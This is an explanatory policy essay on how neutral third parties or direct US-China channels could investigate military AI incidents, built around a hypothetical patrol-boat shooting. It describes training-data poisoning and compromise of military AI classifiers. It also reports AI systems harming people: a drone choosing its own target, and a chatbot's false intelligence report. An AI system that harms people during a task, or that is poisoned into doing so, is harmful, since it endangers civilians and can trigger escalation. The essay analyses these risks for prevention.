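# Neutral third parties in military AI incidents: what they can verify and whether they can prevent escalation

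## Military AI incidents and the roles a third party can play

A military AI incident is an event in which a military system that uses artificial intelligence (AI) causes or threatens harm to another state, whether because the system malfunctioned, was compromised, was misused or was following orders. The system may be a weapon that selects its own targets, or software that only advises the people who select them. The other state then has to judge whether the incident was an attack or an accident, often with little evidence and with its own forces on alert. A wrong judgment can cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent because one side acts in ways it did not intend as escalation, or did not expect the other side to see as escalation.

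A neutral third party is a state, an international organisation or an expert body outside the dispute that both sides accept for a defined task. Governments have called on such parties after naval and air incidents for more than a century. No neutral channel devoted to military AI incidents is publicly known, and the incident channel between the United States and China includes no third party. Broadly, some people favour bringing in a neutral party, others favour relying on direct lines between the rivals, and others expect neither to work when it matters.

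### Why an AI incident is hard to read

In a hypothetical case, State A's armed uncrewed patrol boat fires on State B's coastguard cutter and kills four people. A's government announces that the boat's target classifier, the software that sorts radar and camera contacts into threats and non-threats, failed. B's cabinet has two days to decide whether to retaliate.

If a crewed boat had fired, someone aboard would know whether an order came, and A's admirals could question that person the same evening. On the uncrewed boat, software output may have replaced the gunner's decision. B therefore has to ask whether a person ordered the shot, the system erred, or someone else tampered with it. A's own government may not know on the first day. B must also consider that A may know and be lying. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues,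 2024) points out that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

Time pressure makes this worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, notes that opponents can mistake military errors for deliberate acts, and that some uses of automation leave less time for checking facts and for political judgment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports the view of an expert named Meserole that de-escalation would be exceedingly difficult once a state has read an AI accident as aggression. This judgment comes from a conversation about nuclear command, not from a series of past cases.

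An incident can also begin with AI used for intelligence analysis, away from any weapon. The Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, in *Американските въоръжени сили вече използват изкуствен интелект в мащабни размери*, relays a CNN report about an American operation against a Chinese-flagged ship supposedly carrying nuclear-weapons material to Iran. A military analyst asked a chatbot a question based on a cargo manifest, and the tool combined public and classified information into a report. A second analyst used another AI tool to convert the text to the standard military format. Commanders called off the operation minutes before it began, with marines preparing to land and fighters in the air, and analysts later found the report completely false. The account is second-hand and rests partly on an unnamed source. If it is right, and the operation had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen marines boarding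 a ship but would have had no way of knowing that a chatbot was involved.

### Four explanations for the same shots

A says the patrol boat malfunctioned. The classifier labelled the cutter a hostile craft and the boat opened fire. That error could have come from thin training data, weak testing, an oversensitive threat setting or a decision to send the boat into waters it wasn't suited for. The developers may never find out which. If B believes the shots were ordered and strikes the boat's home port, A will see the strike as unprovoked because it knows it gave no such order.

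Software can also work as its builders intended and still produce a result that nobody wanted. In one published legal scenario, autonomous underwater vehicles from two states meet just outside the first state's territorial sea. The first state's vehicles move closer and use active sonar, which the second state's vehicles jam, as they were trained to do. The first state's vehicles, trained to treat jamming as hostile, fire warning shots. The second state's vehicles respond with missiles and sink them. An investigator would have to report that nothing had malfunctioned, and a suspicious minister could take that finding as proof of intent. Every other vehicle with the same rules would act the same way. Old data can have a similar effect on software that gives advice. According to BNT, an American strike on a school in Iran that killed 168 children was based on AI analysis of outdated data.

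Compromise means that an outsider corrupted the data A used to train the classifier, or broke into the boat's software after A tested it. In another scenario from the same legal literature, a state poisons its rival's training data, and the rival's vehicles then fire on a cruise ship and a naval operations centre of a neighbouring country. If the patrol boat was compromised in a similar way, B would be retaliating against a fellow victim, which may be what the outsider wanted.

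The remaining possibility is a deliberate attack presented as a malfunction. A orders the shots, perhaps to test B's nerve, and blames the classifier, expecting B to accept the excuse. If B doesn't believe it and fires back, the exchange may escalate beyond anything A planned. If B accepts it, A learns that the excuse works and may use it again, and B will then be slower to believe that a real failure was an accident.

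Real events combine these explanations. According to a New York Times investigation relayed in the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, on 6 July 2026 operators launched Russian drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, with no radio link back. One drone's software selected a target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. That flight involved an order, a selection by software and a miss. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, but for A and B, which are not, it would matter a great deal how much each factor contributed.

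### Weights, compute, hashes and verification

An investigator who wants to tell these explanations apart has to examine software, and some technical vocabulary is unavoidable.

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model behaves. The patrol boat's classifier consists largely of a file of these weights, so anyone who alters the file can change what the boat treats as a target.

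Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Training the largest models takes a lot of compute, while running a small one can take very little. Two of the Zaporizhzhia drones carried an Nvidia minicomputer whose price starts at $249, according to the Hindustan Times.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes. Suppose A had deposited the hash of its approved weights with a third party before the boat sailed. An inspector could then calculate the hash of the weights file aboard and compare it with the deposited one. A mismatch would show that the file had changed, but not who changed it. Even if the hashes matched, the inspector could not tell from them whether someone had ordered the shots.

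Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state's claim is true or whether the state has kept its promise. Arms inspectors usually verify promises, such as a limit on the number of missiles. In the patrol-boat case, they would have to verify a claim about what caused a single event.

### Force used by mistake

International law is unsettled on whether a state acts unlawfully when it uses force in honest error. The UN Charter forbids force between states but preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state that fires at a nonexistent threat has acted unlawfully, however careful it was. A more lenient reading excuses an error that was honest and objectively reasonable. The United States leaned towards the lenient reading in 1988, after its forces shot down a civilian aircraft in mistaken self-defence, and several other governments, including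 those of Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree.

Another of the underwater-vehicle scenarios applies both readings to AI. A state keeps a fleet of armed autonomous vehicles at sea, built to launch missiles when they detect an actual or imminent attack. The state has put them through its military's standard tests. Two foreign warships cross its territorial sea in innocent passage, the peaceful transit that the law of the sea permits. The vehicles' faulty AI classifies their passage as an imminent attack, and the vehicles launch missiles that sink both ships.

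Under a strict reading of the law, that is a wrongful act. Under a lenient reading, it may not be if the state can show that it took reasonable precautions, such as sufficient training data, realistic tests and a proper weapons review. Even then, the state may owe compensation. Some legal scholarship recommends a stricter standard that would also require friendly hackers to try to break in, trials against rival systems and a very high confidence level before deployment. A state that met this standard would probably have found the fault.

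A also cannot expect to shift responsibility onto the machine. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) proposes that, in the extreme case of weapons that learn and change their own rules of operation, the law should attribute the weapons' conduct to the state that fields them, much as it does with the conduct of a state organ.

B's legal position also depends on the facts. Self-defence must be necessary, and if B believes that the boat malfunctioned and that A has withdrawn the others, it should conclude that a strike is unnecessary. To be believed, A would have to contact B at once and perhaps open the boat's records to inspection. But those records describe a weapon still in service, and B is the last state A would want to show them to. A third party might offer a way around this problem.

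### Five roles, from messenger to inspector

Article 33 of the UN Charter, which opens *Chapter VI* on peaceful settlement, requires the parties to a dangerous dispute to first seek a solution through negotiation, enquiry, mediation or other peaceful means "of their own choice". No state has a legal duty to use a particular means unless it has already agreed to it, according to a 2018 speech from the UN's legal office. Two peace conferences at The Hague produced more detailed rules, the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* of 1899 and an expanded version, the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*. States are still joining the 1907 treaty. Argentina ratified it in December 2024 and Armenia acceded in April 2025, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

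**Carrying messages and hosting talks** is the least intrusive role. In the narrow sense, "good offices" means bringing the sides into contact without proposing terms. Under the 1907 Convention, any outside power may offer good offices, even during hostilities, and neither side may regard the offer as an unfriendly act. The offer needs no permission, but the work itself requires acceptance by all the parties, according to a 1992 United Nations handbook. The third party then meets each side informally and passes its position to the other, travelling between capitals if direct contact has broken down. In the patrol-boat case, a trusted foreign ministry could start within hours. It could pass on A's assurance that every boat of the type is back in port, but it could not tell B whether the assurance was true just by carrying messages.

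**Mediation** begins when the third party proposes terms of its own. Both sides must consent, and either can end it by declaring the proposals unacceptable. The proposals are only advice. Under Article 7 of the 1907 Convention, accepting mediation does not delay mobilisation or interrupt military operations unless the parties agree otherwise. This matters with a two-day deadline, because B could accept a mediator and still go on preparing its strike. Article 8 describes a special form in which each side picks a power to speak for it, and the two disputants stop all direct communication on the subject for up to thirty days. That would be an odd choice for A and B, since A could no longer send technical evidence directly to B, which is the quickest route.

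**A protecting power** is a state that represents another state's interests in a country with which that state has no diplomatic relations. All three states must consent. *Swiss Peace Mediation* (2025), by the Swiss Peace and Human Rights Division, lists eight current Swiss mandates, including one to represent American interests in Iran since 1980. It classes these mandates, like hosting and mediation, as good offices in a broader sense. Switzerland held 36 mandates during the First World War, according to the historian Liliane Stadler in Swissinfo's *Does neutrality promote peace?*. The role is more intrusive than mediation because it gives the protecting power a lasting official function inside one of the rival states. It would help A and B only if they had already broken off relations, and mainly as a tested channel for messages.

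**Inquiry** is the first role that addresses what happened aboard the boat. A commission of inquiry establishes facts, and Article 35 of the 1907 Convention leaves the parties entirely free to decide what follows from them. The two states must first conclude a special agreement that defines the facts to be examined and the commissioners' powers. Unless they choose another method, each side appoints two members and these four pick a fifth. If they cannot agree, the fallback procedure allows two more months to reach agreement before the parties draw lots. The commission needs permission to enter a state's territory, and each side promises to supply evidence only "as fully as they may think possible", so A could join the inquiry and still withhold the weights.

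Article 9 also recommends inquiry only for disputes that involve "neither honour nor vital interests". The deaths of four coastguards plainly involve B's honour and arguably its vital interests. The article does not forbid A and B from agreeing to an inquiry anyway, but they could not claim that the treaty recommends one.

Some forms of inquiry are faster or more binding. According to the United Nations handbook, one person can conduct an inquiry, for example a representative whom the Secretary-General appoints at the parties' request. Some treaties make an inquiry's findings conclusive or let one side start the process alone. Under Article 34 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council may investigate a dispute on its own authority, although a visit to A's naval base would ordinarily still require A's consent. Attempts to keep investigators on call have had little success. When the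 handbook appeared, a panel for inquiry and conciliation that the General Assembly created in 1949 had never been used, and a register of fact-finding experts, with 189 names from 42 states, had not changed since 1970.

**Standing verification** is the most extensive role. A body with continuing access would already hold hashes and test records before an incident, and could inspect soon afterward without first negotiating its mandate. The Hague Conventions contain no such role for weapons software, so A and B would need a new agreement in which each consented in advance to inspections that might later embarrass it. The closest legal models are permanent fact-finding commissions with jurisdiction that states accept by treaty before a dispute arises.

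Arrangements that don't require an inspector could provide part of the benefit. Shoker and colleagues suggest that states disclose known vulnerabilities in their AI systems. If one of these later caused an incident, a claim of malfunction would be easier to believe. The American think tank CNAS (2021) proposes shared standards for notifications about AI-enabled systems. Both are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misreading without limiting arms. Work on AI incidents in general is less helpful. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) sets out when an incident should go to international responders, but its criteria exclude military applications.

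## The case for a neutral third party

After the shooting, A's government tells B that the patrol boat malfunctioned. It would say the same if an admiral had ordered the shots, because the claim is easy to make and a confession could provoke a missile strike on the boat's home port. B therefore can't tell from the statement whether the classifier failed or an admiral gave the order. A neutral third party accepted by both governments could examine evidence that A won't show B, give B's cabinet a reason to hold its fire, and carry messages if the two governments stop speaking.

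### A claim that costs nothing

A can try to support its claim without outside help by making a sacrifice. It could withdraw every boat of the type from service, which would leave its coast thinly patrolled, or pay the families of the dead coastguards. B might find these steps more convincing than a statement, but a state that had attacked on purpose could take them too. The boat's order log, sensor data and weights contain better evidence, but A wants to keep them from B.

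Even complete honesty from A might not be enough. The Centre for International Law's *Peace in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a webinar at which Samuel White, a specialist in military law, warned that altered training data can change how an AI system behaves without its user noticing. If an outsider had poisoned the classifier's training data, A could sincerely report an ordinary fault and be wrong. B would then need someone to check A's competence as well as its honesty.

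The United States would have faced the same difficulty if it had gone ahead with its reported operation against a Chinese-flagged ship. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) repeats a source's claim to CNN that the chatbot's error "almost started a war", but it relays the same CNN report as BNT, so it is not independent confirmation. If marines had boarded the ship and Washington had blamed the chatbot, Beijing could have answered that any navy caught boarding a foreign ship would find an excuse. To prove that the chatbot was at fault, Washington would have had to produce its partly classified report. Washington would have been very unlikely to give that report to Beijing, but it might have let a few vetted outsiders read it.

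### What an inquiry is worth, in numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how much an inquiry could change B's mind. "Malfunction" covers every case in which A gave no order to fire, including when the boat was hacked.

Suppose B's intelligence service estimates a 40% chance that the incident was a malfunction and a 60% chance that it was a deliberate attack. If A would call it a malfunction in either case, A's statement leaves those estimates unchanged. The statement would be slight evidence of a malfunction if some attackers preferred to claim responsibility, as a state might after firing to warn a rival away from disputed waters. If one attacker in five would do so, a denial would raise B's estimate of the chance of a malfunction to about 45%, which is still a weak basis for holding back.

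Now suppose both sides let a neutral team inspect the boat. The team clears A in 32 of the 40 real malfunctions (80%) and wrongly clears A in 6 of the 60 deliberate attacks (10%). Of the 38 cases in which the team clears A, 32 are real malfunctions, so when B hears that A is cleared, its estimate that the incident was a malfunction rises from 40% to about 84%.

If A can fool the team more easily, the result is much weaker. Suppose the team still clears A in 80% of real malfunctions (32 cases) but also in 40% of deliberate attacks (24 cases). Of the 56 cases in which the team clears A, 32 are real malfunctions, so a clearance raises B's estimate of the chance of a malfunction to only about 57%.

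In general, if an inquiry clears a share *s* of real malfunctions and a share *f* of deliberate attacks, B's estimate after a clearance is 0.4*s* / (0.4*s* + 0.6*f*). The table gives B's estimate for these two teams and two others, both when the team clears A and when it does not.

| Real malfunctions cleared | Attacks wrongly cleared | Chance of malfunction if the team clears A | Chance of malfunction if it does not |
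|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | about 84% | about 13% |
| 80% | 40% | about 57% | about 18% |
| 100% | 40% | about 63% | 0% |
| 80% | 5% | about 91% | about 12% |

If a team recognises every real malfunction but also clears 40% of attacks, its clearance raises B's confidence that the incident was a malfunction to only 63%. The figure rises to 91% for a team that misses a fifth of real malfunctions but clears only 5% of attacks. The value of a clearance depends mainly on how hard the inquiry is to fool. An inquiry that is hard to fool is difficult to arrange when A owns the boat and decides what the inspectors see. A team of distinguished diplomats would be worth little to B if they read only the documents that A selects.

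Suppose also that B's cabinet will refrain from striking only if it thinks malfunction is at least 75% likely. Without an inquiry, B strikes in all 100 cases, including 40 in which A gave no order. With the first team in the table, B strikes only in the 62 cases in which the team does not clear A, and 8 of those strikes are mistakes. The second team clears A more often, but B still strikes in all 100 cases, because malfunction is only 57% likely even when that team clears A.

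When the first team does not clear A (last column of the table), B's estimate of malfunction falls from 40% to about 13%, and B is more inclined to strike than before the inspection. In 8 of these 62 cases, A is innocent and has made its position worse by letting the inspectors in. An inquiry could reduce this harm by reporting "we could not tell" separately from "we found signs of an order". If damaged records leave the team unable to tell equally often in accidents and in attacks, "we could not tell" does not change B's estimate.

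A's response to the offer of an inquiry is informative too, because a guilty government has more to fear from inspectors. If A would agree in 80% of malfunctions and only 40% of attacks, its agreement would raise B's estimate of the probability of a malfunction to about 57%, before any inspection. A refusal would lower it to about 18%. This inference fails if an innocent A would refuse as often as a guilty one to protect its military secrets, so B should read less into a refusal when the weapon is sensitive.

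### A reason to wait and a way to talk

B's cabinet has two days, and choosing the members of an inquiry under the Hague rules could take longer than that. A third party can still be useful in the meantime. Ministers who simply wait may look weak to their own public, but they can defend waiting for inspectors to report. *Fact-Finding in International Law* (Braverman 2026) recounts that Friedrich Martens, the Russian diplomat who conceived the Hague commissions of inquiry, meant them both to find the truth and to calm tensions. Martens thought both depended on the two governments agreeing to the commission.

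Military AI makes the calming purpose more important because it shortens the time for judgment. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many participants raised this concern about time at a three-day meeting of UN members. If A and B both expect the other to act within hours, each has a reason to move first. An agreed pause while a neutral team flies in would weaken that reason, if both sides kept to it.

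Waiting is risky for B, though. If A did attack on purpose, it could use the pause to move its boats, reload them or prepare another attack. B would reasonably want something in return, such as a promise that every boat of the type will stay in port. That promise is much easier to check than a claim about a classifier. A neutral officer on the quay can count hulls on the first afternoon and report to B the same evening. B would not learn from the count why the boat fired, but it would know that the boats in port could not fire on another cutter that night, which might matter most to its cabinet.

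Third, a neutral party could carry messages between the two governments. If B expels A's ambassador and stops taking calls, A's engineers could find the fault on the second morning and have no quick way to tell B. A neutral foreign ministry could pass on the finding, along with admissions that A would not make in public. For example, A's navy might be willing to acknowledge that it had set the classifier's threat threshold too low if only B's government and the intermediary would know. But B's ministers would then have to defend their restraint to the public without giving the reason for it.

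### Proposals from ceasefires and fact-finding

The most detailed plans for neutral help come from outside the field of AI. One is *Third-party Support for Ceasefire Mediation in Ukraine* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains officials and hosts security talks. In it, Walter Kemp argues that the Russian and Ukrainian armies need a joint body to manage a possible ceasefire. Because the armies don't trust each other and may not want to talk, he suggests three ways of adding outsiders to that body.

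Kemp's most ambitious option is a supervisory board of generals from other countries. Each side would nominate one to three countries to send an officer, and the two sides could also agree on a general from a country acceptable to both. The board would carry messages between the opposing commanders, help coordinate inspection visits and assist with investigations of alleged violations, including by helping to distinguish violations from mere incidents. B has to answer a similar question about the patrol boat. Kemp thinks the parties may well find such a board too intrusive. He also sees a risk that they would leave their own responsibilities to it and then blame it for failures.

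A lighter option is a small pool of experts whom the parties could call on quickly and discreetly. The experts would help keep lines of communication open, draft technical agreements and standardise the format of reports. They would act only on request, and their advice would not be binding. A and B could easily adapt this by adding people who understand machine learning to the pool. A common format for incident reports would also let B see at once if A had left out required information, such as the time of the last software update.

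Kemp's remaining option is a separate body of impartial advisers who would analyse information about the ceasefire and, if the parties asked, join investigations. For A and B, these advisers would probably suit a technical inquiry best, because they could study the evidence without having to supervise either navy. But all three options assume a ceasefire. A and B are at peace, and their navies would first have to create the joint body.

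In JURIST's *The Case for Structured Patience*, the American lawyer David Crane, founding chief prosecutor of the UN-backed Special Court for Sierra Leone, proposes a standing International Office of Deconfliction, which would also deal with the war in Ukraine. "Deconfliction" is the military term for keeping forces from colliding or firing on each other by accident. A council of neutral states would govern the office and professional staff would run it. Russia and Ukraine could each send liaison officers, who could clarify incidents and relay information but not negotiate. Working groups would handle technical subjects such as nuclear safety and cyber incidents. Crane also wants the office to keep a record of clarified incidents to reduce miscalculation.

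Crane deliberately limits the office's powers. It would take no position on borders and impose no decisions, so neither side would have to concede anything by using it. In his view, the neutral members would give both governments political cover to take part. He suggests that the office could open without the consent of Russia or Ukraine and wait until they were ready. It could set up a meeting room and a secure telephone line that way, but it could not put an inspector aboard A's patrol boat without A's consent. Crane's plan includes cyber incidents but does not mention AI, so a working group on AI would be an addition.

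The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body, already examines compliance with the law of armed conflict. Braverman argues that its good-offices mandate has let it get around the strict conditions on its formal inquiries. She adds that it reports confidentially to the parties, which would suit a state that wants to keep details of its weapon secret. Because the Commission's expertise is in the law of war, it would need outside engineers to judge a classifier.

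Braverman's account also suggests that A and B should ask for an inquiry that establishes facts without ruling on guilt. Of the 79 inquiries that UN bodies have authorised since 1963, only five had the express consent of the state concerned. Most modern inquiries look into human rights abuses and aim to hold someone responsible, while the Hague commissions aimed to settle disputes between states. She cites the legal scholar Shiri Krebs's finding that terms such as "war crimes" are likely to trigger emotional biases and make a report seem less fair. An inquiry that reports "no order to fire reached the boat between 04:00 and 04:20" gives each cabinet less to resent than one that also rules on A's guilt. B may still want a ruling on compensation, but it doesn't need one within two days.

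### Proposals made for AI

Proposals for military AI are less developed and mostly rely on contact between states. The closest to a neutral inquiry appears in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which ran regional consultations for a series of summits on responsible military AI. The paper describes an exercise in which participants reviewed a fictional use of an AI system that had unintended consequences, some of which followed a malfunction. They recommended suspending the system at once and sending in specialist units to retrace the decisions, find the source of the fault and look for outside interference. They also wanted states to cooperate after a crisis and to involve international organisations where appropriate, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency if the incident had a nuclear aspect.

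The participants asked how to ensure that the right body leads a joint investigation, but did not name one. In separate discussions on building trust, experts from outside government supported talks facilitated by third parties and called for neutral spaces for dialogue. Together, these ideas include most parts of a neutral channel, but nobody in the consultations combined them into a plan with a mandate and a staff.

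Participants in the exercise also voted on safeguards for three kinds of AI system, and independent third-party review consistently drew few votes. It drew almost none in the consultation for West Asia and the Middle East, while Europeans and North Americans were more open to it. The votes show that outside reviewers make some governments nervous about confidentiality even when there is no fighting, but they don't measure support for a neutral inquiry after an incident, because participants were choosing checks on systems that their own states might buy.

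An advisory board to the UN Secretary-General has considered military AI as part of a wider study of confidence-building measures. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), practical measures for new technologies could include arrangements for notifying other states of incidents, communication channels to prevent escalation, and shared technical terms. For military AI, the board adds common testing standards and structured dialogues between states. None of these measures gives a neutral body the task of investigating an incident. The board expects measures for new technologies to remain non-binding in the near term. It will make its full recommendations in June 2027.

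The board also found it hard to decide whether measures for military AI should address safety risks, security risks or both. In the patrol boat case, B can't tell on the first day whether the classifier failed because of thin training data, which is a safety problem, or because a hacker altered it, which is a security problem. If a channel handled only one kind of problem, the people using it could spend the two days arguing over whether it covered the incident.

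Other proposals for military AI rely on the rival states themselves. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief, calls for protocols for notifying other states of incidents and for joint verification mechanisms, notably between the United States and China. The two states would verify together, although they could presumably invite a neutral chair. A GCSP roundtable on AI in nuclear command produced the idea of a mechanism for the five permanent members of the Security Council to communicate quickly and directly, without a neutral party, if an AI system malfunctions or raises doubts.

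Research on civilian AI goes further on investigation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches an international verifier for rules on developing and deploying large AI systems. The verifier could first ask a state for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and in more serious cases demand closer checks or a temporary halt to computing clusters. A and B could borrow this sequence, since asking for clarification takes little effort and gives A a chance to explain itself before anyone asks to board the boat. The rest of the proposal transfers poorly because the verifier is designed for large-scale computing, and a patrol boat's classifier may run on a single small chip.

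Mediators who work with AI often have a different use in mind, such as monitoring ceasefires. At the webinar where White spoke, a lawyer who had helped mediate talks on Colombia in Doha described how satellite alerts, drones and software could detect possible violations. Such tools could help a neutral team confirm that A's boats were in port, but they weren't designed to find out why one of those boats fired.

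A and B could shorten the delay by preparing an agreement before an incident. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI crises, because decision-makers will have too little time to negotiate from scratch. Its recommendation is about AI in general, but it suits military incidents well. The two navies could agree in peacetime on who would inspect a boat, which records its owner must seal in the first hour, and what the inspectors may tell the other side. After a shooting, the governments would only have to decide whether to use the agreement, which a cabinet can do in an afternoon.

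## The case for direct channels between rivals

A and B could sign this kind of agreement without involving anyone else. A's engineers are the only people who can explain the classifier on the first evening, and B's coastguard holds the radar tracks and the damaged cutter. Supporters of direct channels argue that an intermediary adds delay, another set of interests and one more place from which A's secrets could leak. Most of their proposals concern the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and whose ships and aircraft often meet in the western Pacific.

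A denial from A is no more believable over a direct line than in a public statement. Supporters of direct channels therefore have to show that a channel can carry something more convincing, such as technical detail that B can compare with its own recordings, or a history of honest reports about smaller faults.

### A narrow line run by civilian agencies

The most detailed design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh (2026) recommend a dedicated line on which the United States and China could notify each other of urgent AI incidents. They call their recommendations provisional and wrote them before the two governments announced a channel of their own.

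They use "incident" to mean a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly becomes less accurate doesn't qualify. Their examples include thieves stealing a leading model's weights and spreading them across the world, and a compromised AI system attacking power grids or other vital services in several countries.

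Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel bilateral because the United States and China have the most capable AI, and because every additional government brings its own agenda and slows coordination. They would also make it voluntary. Neither side would take on an enforceable duty or gain an advantage over the other by joining. This matters because American officials may fear that China will ask for concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried, since neither would then hold up a channel it wanted for itself.

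They see some signs of this. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight of the most advanced systems. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi Jinping has spoken of "technological loss of control".

The line would carry only technical facts about an incident, not arguments about who was responsible, intelligence exchanges or wider disputes over AI policy. After the patrol-boat shooting, A could use the line to report when it last updated the classifier, what label the classifier gave the cutter and whether A had ordered the other boats home. B could ask which sensor the classifier had relied on, but would have to demand an admission of guilt elsewhere. The engineers could then keep exchanging facts while the two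 foreign ministers accused each other in public.

Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because they expect military institutions to be more exposed to political shocks. In one version, the State Department would lead for the United States, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with the leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Specialists on each side could then receive a notification before it went up the political chain.

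These agencies know a lot about commercial models, but they don't hold the records of a navy's patrol boats. A civilian official in A would have to get the boat's log from an admiral, who might refuse. The American centre that exchanges nuclear notifications offers a partial remedy, because a diplomat directs it and its deputy is a serving military officer. Elmgren and Koh suggest a similar pairing for AI but would give the second post to someone from the civilian AI centre, although an officer would be more useful for military incidents.

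The paper also recommends that both governments formally recognise the channel, use it regularly outside emergencies and agree on a standard form for notifications. It acknowledges that neither country has a well-developed system for collecting reports of AI incidents at home, so a government may not know about a failure that it ought to report. It recommends starting anyway, because building the channel will take time too. The design allows more participants to be added later, so a neutral party could join once the channel was working.

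One exclusion makes the design hard to apply to the patrol boat. Elmgren and Koh would use different mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to the other state. If B suspects an attack, it may therefore decide not to ask over the line, just when a technical answer would help most. A workable rule would let either side open the line whenever an AI system might have caused the harm, and keep it open whatever the two governments believe about intent.

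Another IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, gives the armed forces a larger role. It proposes a standing dialogue with a coordinating group and several subgroups, some of them military. The dialogue would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents. The report also proposes adapting existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world, which would include a patrol boat. The incident review is the closest either design comes to an inquiry, but the two states would conduct it alone and each would decide what to show the other.

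### Rules that a radar can check

Godek and Elmgren take their format from maritime talks between the American and Chinese militaries. The best-known forerunner of such talks is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. In the 1960s their warships had shadowed each other at close range, cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, while aircraft flew low over the ships. The agreement did not limit the number or type of weapons either navy could have.

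Under the agreement, ships had to keep well clear of each other to avoid collisions, and ships following a foreign vessel had to stay at a safe distance. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and they could not shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots had to take great care near ships and could not perform aerobatics over them. The two navies also agreed to announce their manoeuvres with recognised signals.

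The agreement also gave the navies their own direct channel. Each side reported collisions and other incidents through the other's naval attaché, a military diplomat posted to its capital, and delegations met every year to review the record. The people who discussed a near miss therefore understood ship-handling and could compare photographs and charts of each ship's course without asking what the captain had been thinking.

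CNAS drew on this model in 2021 to propose an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, with rules for how autonomous military systems behave around other states' forces. Such rules suit AI because they concern outward behaviour, which another state can check without seeing any code. B can't see from its cutter how much of the patrol boat's steering is under software control, but it can measure how close the boat comes and film where its gun is pointing.

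A and B might agree, for example, that an armed uncrewed boat must stay 1,000 metres from any crewed vessel, keep its gun pointing forward and stop when it receives an agreed radio signal. The boat has nobody aboard to answer a call, so A would also have to name a duty officer on shore who could stop it. If the boat came within 600 metres of a cutter in March, B could raise the matter the same week, using the radar track as evidence. A could then find a fault in the classifier or the steering months before anyone was killed.

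The rules would be less useful after the shooting. B already knows that the boat broke them, and its radar track can't show whether an admiral gave the order. The 1972 agreement also did not stop Soviet warships from deliberately bumping two American ships in the Black Sea in February 1988. Moscow did this because it rejected the American claim to a right of passage there, and each side knew what the other had done and why.

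Simple rules can also be exploited. If B knows that A's boats always turn away at 1,000 metres, B can use its own vessels to herd them out of disputed waters. A may then loosen the rule in secret or stop following it. The owner of an uncrewed craft also has to consider that a rival may treat it more roughly than a crewed ship.

The return of a seized American underwater glider in December 2016 modestly supports the case for direct contact. A Chinese naval crew took the glider, an uncrewed craft that collects ocean data, in the South China Sea. The United States protested and dealt with China directly, and China returned the glider five days after taking it. But nobody was hurt, the glider was unarmed, and both governments knew that the seizure was deliberate. They had to agree on what would happen to the craft, which is much easier than agreeing on why a machine opened fire.

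### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House described a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry described the arrangement in similar terms but called the technology AI.

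The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026) reported that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first talks on AI had taken place within the two countries' trade mechanism. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as the chairs. Civilians therefore lead the dialogue, as Elmgren and Koh wanted, but they are economic officials instead of diplomats and AI regulators. They can reach their leaders quickly, but they would need help from defence ministries to explain why a naval drone had fired, and a tariff dispute could disrupt their meetings.

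On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, even as they competed. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that the dialogue was to create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command.

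No public statement defines a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public materials about who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. The published terms also leave unclear whether the channel covers military incidents. If A and B had the same arrangement, A's duty officer might not know whether he was allowed to report the patrol boat, or whom to call.

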